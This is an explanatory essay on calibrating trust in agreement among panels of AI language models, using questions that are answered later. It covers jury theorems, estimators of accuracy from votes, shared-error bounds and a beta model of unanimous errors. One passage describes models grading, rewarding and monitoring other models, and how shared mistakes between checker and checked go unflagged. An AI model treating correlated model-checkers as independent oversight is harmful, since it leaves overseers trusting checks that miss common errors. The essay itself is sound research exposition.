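# Calibrating trust in agreement among AI models, using questions that are later answered

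## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

When several artificial intelligence models separately give the same answer to a question, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such agreement has been right before. Calibrating trust in agreement means measuring that frequency on questions whose correct answers become known later, then using it to decide how much to trust the models when they agree on questions that nobody can check. These are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

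Suppose someone asks five AI models from different companies, each in a separate session, whether this claim is true: thirty years of daily exposure to a certain low dose of a new solvent does not damage the human liver. All five answer that it is true. Toxicologists may have opinions and perhaps data from rats, but nobody will run a thirty-year experiment on people to check. Do five matching answers make the claim 99% likely, 90% likely, or hardly more likely than one model's answer would?

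A panel is a group of models that each answer the same question without seeing the others' answers. The consensus is the panel's most common answer or, if the answers are probabilities, its combined forecast. The agreement level is the share of members that give the consensus answer. It was 100% for the solvent question and would have been 60% if two of the five models had dissented. Real panels often split. In Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking company, five leading models rated 1,000 user-submitted claims and disagreed on 63% of them.

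### From agreement to a probability

No single author owns the proposal. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Pose questions whose answers nobody has yet but which will come.
2. Record each model's answer and the agreement level before they do.
3. Score the consensus as right or wrong when each question resolves, that is, when an event, an experiment, a proof or some other check that does not rest on the panel's opinion supplies the answer.
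4. Fit a curve from agreement level to the share of consensus answers that were right. The resolved questions behind the curve are the calibration set.
5. Apply the curve to unresolvable claims, those for which no such answer is expected, in principle or in practice.

Some invented figures show what comes out. A panel of five has answered 400 yes/no questions, and all 400 have resolved:

| Agreement level | Questions | Consensus right | Share right |
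|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| 4 of 5 | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| 3 of 5 | 80 | 44 | 55% |

On this curve the solvent claim gets 90%. A calculation that treated the models as independent would give more than 99%, because the members of this panel are individually right about 74% of the time, and five independent members with that accuracy would be right on more than 99% of their unanimous votes. The curve appeals mainly because it accounts for any dependence among the models without anyone having to explain it first.

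### Where the idea comes from, and why people want it

Risk analysts have done something similar with human experts for decades. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a procedure called the classical model, in which experts answer two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the analysts need answered and cannot answer by other means. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the true values or will learn them before the study ends. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges do contain the truth that often would miss three or more times out of ten with probability 0.07, and five or more times with probability 0.002. The analysts weight the experts by this probability and by how narrow their ranges are, then use the same weights for the target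 questions. The solvent claim resembles Colson and Cooke's example of an ideal target question, the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which can be measured in theory but not in practice.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) worked in the same order in *Reciprocal Scoring*, which presents a method for forecasts that nobody can score: forecasters predict one another's forecasts. They first tested it on questions with objective outcomes, and the forecasters who used it were as accurate as others who predicted the outcomes directly.

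For AI, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) recommends finding methods of reasoning that work where the true answers are available, then applying them where they are not, as in much of philosophy. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He would test rules of reasoning on questions with knowable answers, such as whether a system with only the data of 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics, and extend the rules that pass to harder topics. He also argued that if people of every party and country trained their own systems for predictive accuracy, and the systems all gave the same answer, outsiders would have a credible signal, much as they do when scientists of different religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply calibration to panels of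 AI judges. Before trusting a vote on new data, they use a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

Trust in agreement among models matters in practice because, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), one language model checking another is now a default tool of AI oversight. Models grade benchmarks, filter training text, supply the reward signals used to train other models, and monitor systems in use. When the checker and the checked model agree, nothing is flagged, even if both have made the same mistake. Some of what models produce is also hard for people to review. A long proof in a narrow specialism may have very few competent readers, and nobody could settle the solvent claim. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that tools could lead people away from the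 truth undetected, because there is no ground truth to check them against, and that trust in the tools could become locked in before it is justified. A measured track record would guard against both dangers, but measuring it on the wrong questions could make the second one worse.

### Scoring confidence

Agreement among different models is easy to confuse with self-consistency, which is agreement among repeated answers from one model. If a model gives the same answer in 40 of 50 samples, its self-consistency is 80%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined self-consistency on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. A model can repeat an answer because it has solved the question or because it makes the same error in every sample.

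A confidence score is calibrated if 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. GPT-4.1's self-consistency is not calibrated when used as a confidence score. Neither is the raw agreement level of the invented panel above, where answers with 100% agreement are right 90% of the time. Step four is meant to correct this.

The usual measure of a set of probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The measure also works for questions without yes-or-no answers. In OpenForecaster, a forecasting project, a model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct, and the outcome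 is whether it was. A panel can be scored the same way, using the consensus as the answer and taking the probability from the curve.

A panel can be right on average without its agreement showing which answers are right. Suppose two panels each reach a correct consensus on 70 questions out of 100. The first is right 70% of the time whatever its level of agreement, so the best anyone can do is assign 70% to every answer. That is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. The second panel is unanimous on 50 questions and right on 48 of them, and it splits on the other 50 and is right on 22. Assigning 96% to the unanimous answers and 44% to the rest is also calibrated, and it scores 0.14. Only the second panel's agreement helps in judging a particular claim, such as the one about the solvent, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it is 70% for both panels.

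### When models err together

Error correlation is how far two models tend to be wrong on the same questions, beyond what their separate error rates imply. Gorbett and colleagues give the arithmetic for true/false claims. Let two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. They both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

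If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 0.5% of the false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, ten times the uncorrelated rate, reached when the weaker model repeats every mistake of the better one. Each model's own error rate is the same in all three cases.

Hossain and colleagues use the average correlation ρ among n judges to calculate an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Their main panel had ten judges and an average correlation of 0.21, which gives about 3.5 effective judges. This number measures how much statistical information is lost to correlation, and they warn that it does not predict how often the majority will be right.

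Two models can also be wrong without agreeing. A shared error is the same wrong answer from two or more models. Suppose three models answer 100 multiple-choice questions, all three miss eight of them, and on five of the eight they pick the same wrong option. The all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong, is 8%. The unanimous-error rate, the share on which every member gives the same wrong answer, is 5%. On yes/no questions the two rates are equal. A reader of the votes can see a split on the three questions where the wrong answers differ, but the other five look the same as questions all three models got right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the unanimous-error rate the "shared-error floor."

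In the 400-question example, the models give a unanimous wrong answer to 20 questions. The unanimous-error rate is therefore 5% of all questions, but 10% of the 200 unanimous answers are wrong. Anyone judging the solvent claim needs the 10% figure, because the models' vote on that claim is already known to be unanimous.

### What the last step assumes

Steps one to four are record-keeping and patience. Step five is an inference, and it rests on four premises.

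The models must not have known the answers to the calibration questions. If a model's training text includes the result of an election, its "forecast" of that election tests memory. Forethought points out that experimenters can control what an AI has seen much more easily than what a person has seen. But answers can still leak indirectly. In Shulman's example from the 80,000 Hours interview, a model trained on whether a recession came in 2008 has also learned something about unemployment.

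The calibration questions must resemble the target claims. Colson and Cooke exclude almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and want questions from the experts' own field. Even questions from the same field can fail to resemble the target claims. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, doubts that skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones. Predicting no change works well over a few months but may work badly over decades. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average wait is fifty years. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better Brier score than one who correctly says 2%.

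The panel must be the same one the curve was fitted to. Companies update and retire their models, and new prompts can also alter the answers, so a curve fitted to last year's panel may not describe this year's. Ding's main data came from runs by members of a graduate course who had not logged the exact model versions. Ding had to repeat part of the comparison on date-stamped versions to make it less likely that an unrecorded difference explained the result.

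Finally, shared errors must be no more common on the target claims than on the calibration questions. This premise is the most open to doubt, because questions can match in subject and style and still differ in how often all the models make the same mistake. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, yet different models' choices showed correlations as high as 0.35, so some agreement is unrelated to knowledge. Such shared habits may matter little where evidence is plentiful, but they could account for much of the agreement on a claim like the one about the solvent. If unanimous answers to claims of that type were wrong 30% of the time, the curve would still give 90%, and the votes would not reveal the error.

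Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that aggregating answers cannot replace verification. A later version of their work, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, gives agreement a smaller role, as a possible warning sign that a question needs extra checking. Their result is a serious objection to counting five votes as five independent pieces of evidence. The proposal does not count votes this way, and it can tolerate correlated errors provided that the correlation is no worse on the target claims than on the calibration set.

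Step five would be safe if the calibration questions and the new questions were exchangeable, meaning they could be swapped without changing their joint statistics. If someone shuffles 500 forecasting questions, fits the curve on 400 and tests it on the other 100, this assumption holds by construction. The solvent claim was not among those 500 questions, so the shuffling does not guarantee that the assumption holds for it. The problem of transfer is whether a reliability measured on one set of questions holds for a different set. Theory alone cannot settle this, because agreement does not determine the error rate when the answers are unknown.

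### Questions whose answers come later

Forecasts, such as whether a named candidate will win or a price will pass some level by June, are the most familiar source of questions that are answered later. There are many of them, and they resolve on known dates. But an event with a 70% chance of happening still fails to happen three times in ten, so it takes many questions to tell a good panel of models from a lucky one.

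Questions about experiments that have not yet been run are closer in subject to the solvent claim. The panel predicts the outcome of a clinical trial or a laboratory study, and the measured result shows whether the prediction was right. Each answer takes time and money to obtain, and if a result already exists in a draft, the models may have had access to it.

Hard problems that can eventually be checked include open questions in mathematics and long research calculations. A proof that a computer can verify line by line can't be right by luck, and these problems are the most similar to those whose answers are too hard for human reviewers to check. The calibration set can include only problems that someone eventually settled.

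Researchers also use benchmarks, which are standard tests with an answer key. Benchmarks can be scored immediately, but because the key existed before the models answered, it is harder to be sure that the models had not already seen it.

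## Theory: what agreement can show when no answers are available

Questions are slow to resolve, and some answers are expensive to obtain. A panel's votes are available at once, and statisticians have known since the 1970s how to estimate accuracy from votes alone. But their methods depend on an assumption about how errors arise that statisticians cannot confirm from the votes, so the proposal needs resolved questions.

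### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet analysed a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If the voters err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters lowers the majority's accuracy, so a single voter does best.

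Votes are independent if, once the true answer is fixed, learning that one voter erred doesn't change the probability that another did. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, put this condition in causal terms, requiring the state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom it usually isn't, because the jurors see the same evidence, which comes between the facts and their votes. If that evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, a thousand jurors who read it perfectly will be wrong just as often. Likewise, five language models judging the solvent claim have probably learned from many of the same rat studies.

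Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem from weaker premises. It implies that large crowds are better than small groups but still fallible. Their *Jury Theorems* describes a tension between the classical premises of independence and competence. Holding the shared evidence fixed can restore independence, but that evidence is misleading on some questions, and on those each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

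The arithmetic appears in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). Let N voters each have accuracy q, and let ρ be the average correlation between their errors. The share of correct votes then varies from question to question with variance

q(1 − q)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

When ρ is zero, the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks towards zero as voters join, and the share settles at q. When ρ is positive, the variance never falls below q(1 − q)ρ. With 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation stays above 20 percentage points however large the panel is, so a question that half the panel gets wrong is only about one standard deviation from the average. The effective number of voters levels off at 1/ρ, which is five in this example. It can be lower for panels of real models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)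 found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about 2.2 votes' worth of independent information on three language-understanding benchmarks.

Correlation also arises when some questions are harder than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) finds that, as more samples are drawn from one model, the accuracy of the majority or plurality answer converges to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. More samples cannot correct the result on the remaining questions. Voting works better on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions, because wrong answers may scatter over many values and the right one can then win with less than half the votes.

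### Working back from votes to accuracy

Condorcet's theorem starts from a known accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, instead estimated accuracy from observers' responses. They considered a medical setting in which observers record facts about patients and sometimes make mistakes, and nobody has the true answers.

The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and scores every observer against those answers to estimate their error rates. It then recalculates the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to observers with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) notes that the method treats all questions as equally difficult, can settle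 on different solutions from different starting points, and assumes that errors are independent once the truth is fixed. To reduce the dependence on the starting point, *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) calculates accuracies from the covariances between votes, but this approach also requires independent errors.

For yes/no claims the reasoning takes only a few lines of algebra, which Platanios, Blum and Mitchell set out in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they err together on a share e₁₂ of the claims, then they agree on a share

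a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

Now suppose that the errors are independent and that each model is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. Then e₁₂ equals e₁e₂. Writing q₁ and q₂ for the two accuracies turns the equation into

2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

The agreement rate between two models gives one equation with two unknowns, the models' accuracies. Three models form three pairs and so give three equations with three unknowns, which is enough to solve for every accuracy if the models do better than chance.

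Accuracy can be estimated from agreement without checking any answers. For example, if three models agree pairwise on 82% of claims (a = 0.82), then 2a − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and each model appears to be (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% accurate.

A shared source can also produce 82% agreement. Suppose all three models learned from a source that is right on 75% of claims, and each model independently reproduces the source's verdict 90% of the time. Each model is then right on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of claims. Any two of them are both wrong on 21% of claims, compared with 9% if their errors were independent, so their error correlation is (0.21 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.57. They agree on 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 2 × 0.21 = 82% of claims.

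| | Independent errors | Common source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 70% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.57 |
| Agreement between any two models | 82% | 82% |
| Claims with a unanimous vote | 73% | 73% |
| Unanimous votes that are wrong | 0.1% | 25% |

If half the claims are true, and errors are as common on true claims as on false ones, the complete records of votes also look the same in both cases, including how often each model dissents alone. In the second case, the formula overstates accuracy by 20 points, and the overstatement is even larger for unanimous votes. When all three models agree in that case, they have almost certainly reproduced the source correctly, so they are wrong about as often as the source is.

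Gorbett and colleagues found signs that Dawid and Skene's method fails in the same way on language models, counting shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. They used the method to estimate each model's error rate, then took the lower of the two rates in a pair as a ceiling on how often both models would accept the same false claim. The rate measured against the true answers exceeded this ceiling in 51 of 78 model pairs on claims about the sentiment of film reviews, and in 39 of 105 pairs on a test of whether one text follows from another.

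### Estimators that allow for dependence

Because independence rarely holds, Platanios and colleagues tried to estimate error rates without assuming it. For N models there are 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each model and one for each group of two or more models erring together. Agreement gives only 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations. With five models, that is 31 unknowns and 26 equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. Platanios and colleagues chose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the observed agreement allows.

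One test of the least-dependence method used classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, from a system that learned facts from the web. They answered questions such as whether Monongahela is a river, across 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled examples in each. When three classifiers were assumed to be fully independent, the estimated error rates differed from the true ones by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some estimates were impossible values. The least-dependence method, with four classifiers, was off by 0.5 points. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, it was off by 11 points with four classifiers and by 4.4 with eight.

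The web classifiers examined different features of a phrase: its spelling, nearby adjectives, nearby verbs and the surrounding words. Their errors were still far from independent, but the differences gave the method some useful information. The method would fail completely for the three models with a common source, because the solution with 90% accuracy fits their agreement perfectly with no dependence, so the least-dependence rule selects it. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises the approach for reducing the full record of votes to agreement rates. That criticism is fair in general, but keeping the full record wouldn't help in this example, because the two records match.

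Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues allow for a more structured kind of dependence. In their model, each classifier follows one of several hidden sources, and the sources err independently. Classifiers that follow the same source have correlated errors. The method uses the covariances between votes to find these groups without any answers. Let r₁₂ be the covariance between classifiers 1 and 2. Four classifiers with four different sources satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₄r₃₂, so large departures from this equality suggest that some classifiers share a source. The method then estimates each source's answers and combines those instead of the individual votes.

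They tried it on a competition to detect cancer mutations, for which laboratories around the world had supplied about a hundred classifiers. On one dataset, a simple majority vote had an error rate of 4.3%, averaged over real mutations and false alarms. A method that assumed independence reduced the error to 2.3%, and did no better when given every classifier's true accuracy. Grouping the classifiers reduced it to 1.8%.

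Grouping works because each group can be checked against the others. If every classifier follows the same hidden source, there is no second group, and Jaffe and colleagues note that their model then cannot distinguish that source from the truth. The three models that agree 82% of the time are in this position. A panel of language models might contain detectable clusters, such as two models from one company, and still have an error that all its models share.

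### Why the votes alone give no guarantee

If the true answer to every claim were reversed, the models' votes and agreement rates would stay the same, but a model with accuracy q would now have accuracy 1 − q. So if three models make independent errors and each pair agrees 82% of the time, the models could be 90% accurate or 10% accurate. Platanios and colleagues rule out the second possibility by assuming that every classifier beats chance. This assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but less safe for claims on which a popular misconception dominates the training text.

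In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to derive a general limit on how well calibration error can be estimated without true answers. Calibration error is the average size of the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. Any estimate based on the questions, the model's confidence and further signals computed from the model, including its agreement with itself, has an expected error of at least min(L, 1)/2 in the worst case. Here L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. If L is 1 or more, the bound is one half, on a scale where calibration error runs from 0 to 1. More unlabelled questions do not lower the bound. A corollary extends the result to a second model acting as judge.

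The proof compares two worlds in which the model gives identical answers and confidences but is perfectly calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other. Any estimate of calibration error made from those answers and confidences is the same in both worlds, so in at least one of them it must be wrong by at least half the difference between the two true errors.

The result applies only to estimators that have no true answers, takes the worst case over every sufficiently smooth gap, and treats the model's overall error rate as unknown. The constant also needs a correction, because Wang's second world has a gap of 1 at high confidence. At 90% confidence, that would require an accuracy of 190%. A gap of 1 is possible only if a model is fully confident and always wrong, or has no confidence and is always right. For a model that always reports 90% confidence, the largest possible gap is 0.9,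 and the same argument still gives a bound, though a slightly smaller one, of 0.45.

Wang also says self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration, which is a stronger claim than a worst-case theorem can support. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is. An added assumption can rule out the second world, as independence among three models does, so the theorem doesn't contradict Platanios and colleagues. Wang's experiments add little evidence on this point. Most correlations between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration gap were not significant, but some tests used so few groups of answers that a correlation of −0.50 had a p-value of 0.67.

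Another of Wang's corollaries is that a calibration monitor trained on one set of questions cannot detect miscalibration on a second set without some answers from the second. This is directly relevant to step five of the proposal, which applies the fitted curve to unresolvable claims.

Even a few known answers can help show whether the models' errors are independent or the models have a common source. Suppose 50 of the claims put to the three models are later resolved. In either case, the panel will have been unanimous on about 36 of them. If the errors are independent, most likely none of those 36 unanimous answers will be wrong. If the models have a common source, about nine will be wrong.

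### What contradictions reveal

Logical rules can reveal some errors when no answers are available. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (2017) uses rules that connect categories. For example, if two categories are mutually exclusive and the classifiers put the same item in both, at least one classifier is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues apply this idea to errors that two language models share.

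Their starting point is the formula given earlier for the rate at which both models accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement (FA). Its first term, p₁p₂, multiplies the two models' rates of accepting false claims and gives the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second term adds the part due to correlation. Reducing the correlation leaves the first term alone, which helps to explain why pairing models from different families barely reduced false agreement in their data. Whatever the correlation, the rate has limits:

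max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Two models cannot share more errors than the better one makes. There is also a lower limit on shared errors, but it matters only for poor models. If each model accepts 60% of false claims, at least 20% of false claims must be accepted by both. In the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the weaker model disagrees with about half of the better model's mistakes and misses the rest.

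Measuring any of these quantities requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues get a lower bound on false agreement without that knowledge by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, they might pair "61 is less than 72" with "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement cannot be lower than this.

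Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while the rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. The votes in a shared flip are consistent and look the same as those of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of shared flips can't be determined from votes alone, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair turns a correct agreement into a shared flip without changing any vote.

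They tested the floor on 15 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters. The claims came from four datasets covering simple facts, inferences from one text to another, yes/no questions about a passage, and the sentiment of film reviews. At first, the floor appeared to account for 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from models that tended to say yes to everything and so often contradicted themselves. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the range fell to 30% to 78%.

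With the same correction, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false for the median pair on each of the three harder datasets. The floor on this share was 2% to 11%. The floor is useful because it requires no assumption about independence. The corresponding upper bound is nearly useless. Without answers, every claim that both models accept could be false, so the bound is the rate at which they accept the same claim. Before the correction, its median was between 71% and 94%, while the actual rate of false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

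The floor also becomes less informative as models become more consistent, because a model that never contradicts itself has a floor of zero, however many false claims it accepts. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read judgements of truth from the models' internal activations. Training on both claims in each pair encouraged the probes to give opposite verdicts. On the questions about passages, the floor caught only 5% of the false agreement between probes of one type trained this way, while shared flips made up 73%. When probes of the same type were trained on only one claim from each pair, the floor caught 20%.

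Poorly written pairs can also make the floor too high. If both claims in a pair are true, accepting both is correct but is counted as a mistake. Even a well-written pair may add nothing to the floor. If the five models also rejected the claim that thirty years of exposure to the solvent damages the liver, their answers would be consistent whether or not the solvent is safe.

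## Theory: why the same unanimous vote can mean different things

A panel is unanimous and wrong only when every model gets the question wrong and all the wrong answers match. Models tend to fail together when a question is hard for all of them, and to give the same wrong answer when one mistake is especially easy to make. Both conditions are more common on some kinds of question than on others, so three matching answers can be almost conclusive in one field and nearly worthless in another.

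### Shared difficulty and shared temptation

Decades before language models existed, some software engineers tried to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate authorship does not guarantee independent failures. For each input, let θ be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions fail together at a rate equal to the average of θ² across inputs. If failures were independent, the rate would be the square of the average θ. The difference is the variance of θ, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

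Suppose versions fail on 10% of inputs on average. If θ, the chance that a version fails on a given input, is 10% for every input, two versions fail together on 1% of inputs. If θ is 50% on a fifth of the inputs and zero on the rest, they fail together on 5%, even though no team has seen another's work.

If a question is hard enough to lower every model's accuracy from 95% to 60%, adding models to the panel is enough to make up for the drop. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the errors that larger panels can't remove come from questions that push accuracy below 50%.

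Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, proves that when a question has more than two possible answers, equal accuracy can lead to opposite voting outcomes. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are all the same, the most common answer over many samples is wrong. If they split evenly between two alternatives, at 30% each, the most common answer is right. The reliability of a unanimous vote also differs. When three samples match, they are right 23% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second.

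Measurements of this second force vary a great deal. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports a milder effect. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 44% of the time, 10 to 12 points above chance. Pairs with a common pre-training lineage did so no more often than other pairs.

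### A beta model of the panel

*LLMs as a Jury* combines the two forces in a statistical model of a panel with M members. Each question has its own probability p that any one member answers it correctly. Given p, the members succeed or fail independently. A member that fails gives the common wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise a wrong answer that nobody else gives.

The values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its mean is a, the average accuracy of the members. Its concentration k determines how tightly the values of p cluster around that mean. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the link between concentration and error correlation. The variance of p is a(1 − a)/(k + 1). Dividing it by a(1 − a), the variance of one member's right-or-wrong result, gives ρ = 1/(k + 1), and so

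k = 1/ρ − 1.

If ρ is close to zero, k is very large and all questions are about equally hard. If ρ is 0.5, k is 1 and most questions are either easy or hard for the whole panel.

The unanimous-error rate then has a closed form:

sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)].

The product of the factors in brackets is the rate at which every member is wrong. The first factor is the chance that one member errs. The second is the chance that another member errs given that the first did, which is higher because a question that one member gets wrong is more likely to be hard. The factor sᴹ is the chance that all M members give the common wrong answer, given that they are all wrong. Replacing 1 − a with a in the brackets and dropping sᴹ gives the rate at which every member is right.

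Take three members with ρ = 0.5, so that k = 1, and let s = 0.5. On easy questions, with a mean accuracy of 90%, the arithmetic is:

- all three right: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.967 = 0.827
- all three wrong: 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.0385
- all three wrong with the same answer: 0.0385 × 0.5³ = 0.005

A unanimous answer is right with probability 0.827 / (0.827 + 0.005), or about 99%. On hard questions, with a mean accuracy of 20%, it becomes:

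- all three right: 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.733 = 0.088
- all three wrong: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.933 = 0.672
- all three wrong with the same answer: 0.672 × 0.5³ = 0.084

Now a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.084), or about 51%. If the hard questions also have more tempting wrong answers, so that s is 0.8, the last line becomes 0.672 × 0.8³ = 0.344 and the probability drops to about 20%.

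| Mean accuracy | s | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 82.7% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 90% | 1 | 82.7% | 3.9% | 96% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 51% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 8.8% | 34.4% | 20% |
| 20% | 1 | 8.8% | 67.2% | 12% |

The rows with s = 1 apply to true/false claims, the kind that Gorbett and colleagues study, because such claims have only one wrong answer. If three models cast matching votes on the solvent claim, which is also true/false, the chance of error is 4% if the claim belongs with questions that models usually get right and 88% if it belongs with questions they usually get wrong.

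Unanimous votes can also become more common without the members becoming more accurate. On the hard questions, raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the share of unanimous votes from 17% to 43%, while the members' accuracy stays at 20%. Mixing easy and hard questions in the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of each and s = 0.5, the fitted curve would assign unanimous answers a 91% probability of being correct, which is too low for the easy questions and far too high for the hard ones.

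Correlation makes unanimous votes slightly less reliable on easy questions but more reliable on hard ones. On the hard questions, with s = 0.5, only 11% of unanimous answers would be right if there were no correlation, compared with 51% when ρ is 0.5. This is because, in the correlated case, a few of the "hard" questions are easy for every member, and most of the correct unanimous votes come from those questions. A low error correlation is therefore not enough to make agreement trustworthy.

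The beta model gives every member the same chance of success on a given question, although real panels mix strong and weak models. It also holds s constant within a set of questions. But questions are often hard because they have a tempting wrong answer, so s probably rises as p falls. If it does, the formula understates the unanimous-error rate.

A deeper limitation is that the model uses the correlation between pairs to predict how the whole panel behaves. Eckhardt and Lee already doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models are all wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and no two have correlated errors. They are never all wrong if each question is missed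 by either none or exactly two of them, but they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions if each is missed by either one or all three. On a mathematics benchmark with 67 models, Chen found an all-wrong rate about 2.5 times what a similar one-factor model predicted.

### How well the beta model fits real panels

*LLMs as a Jury* mainly tests consensus as a way to select among candidate answers, but it also compares the beta model with the results of a four-model panel (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) on seven benchmarks. Five are mathematics tests, from school problems (GSM8K) to competitions (AIME). The other two are GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, which has general questions with up to ten options.

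| Benchmark | Questions | Consensus accuracy: measured | Predicted | Unanimous-error rate: measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 97.3% | 97.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 70.0% | 75.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 43.3% | 53.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPQA | 198 | 36.9% | 38.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
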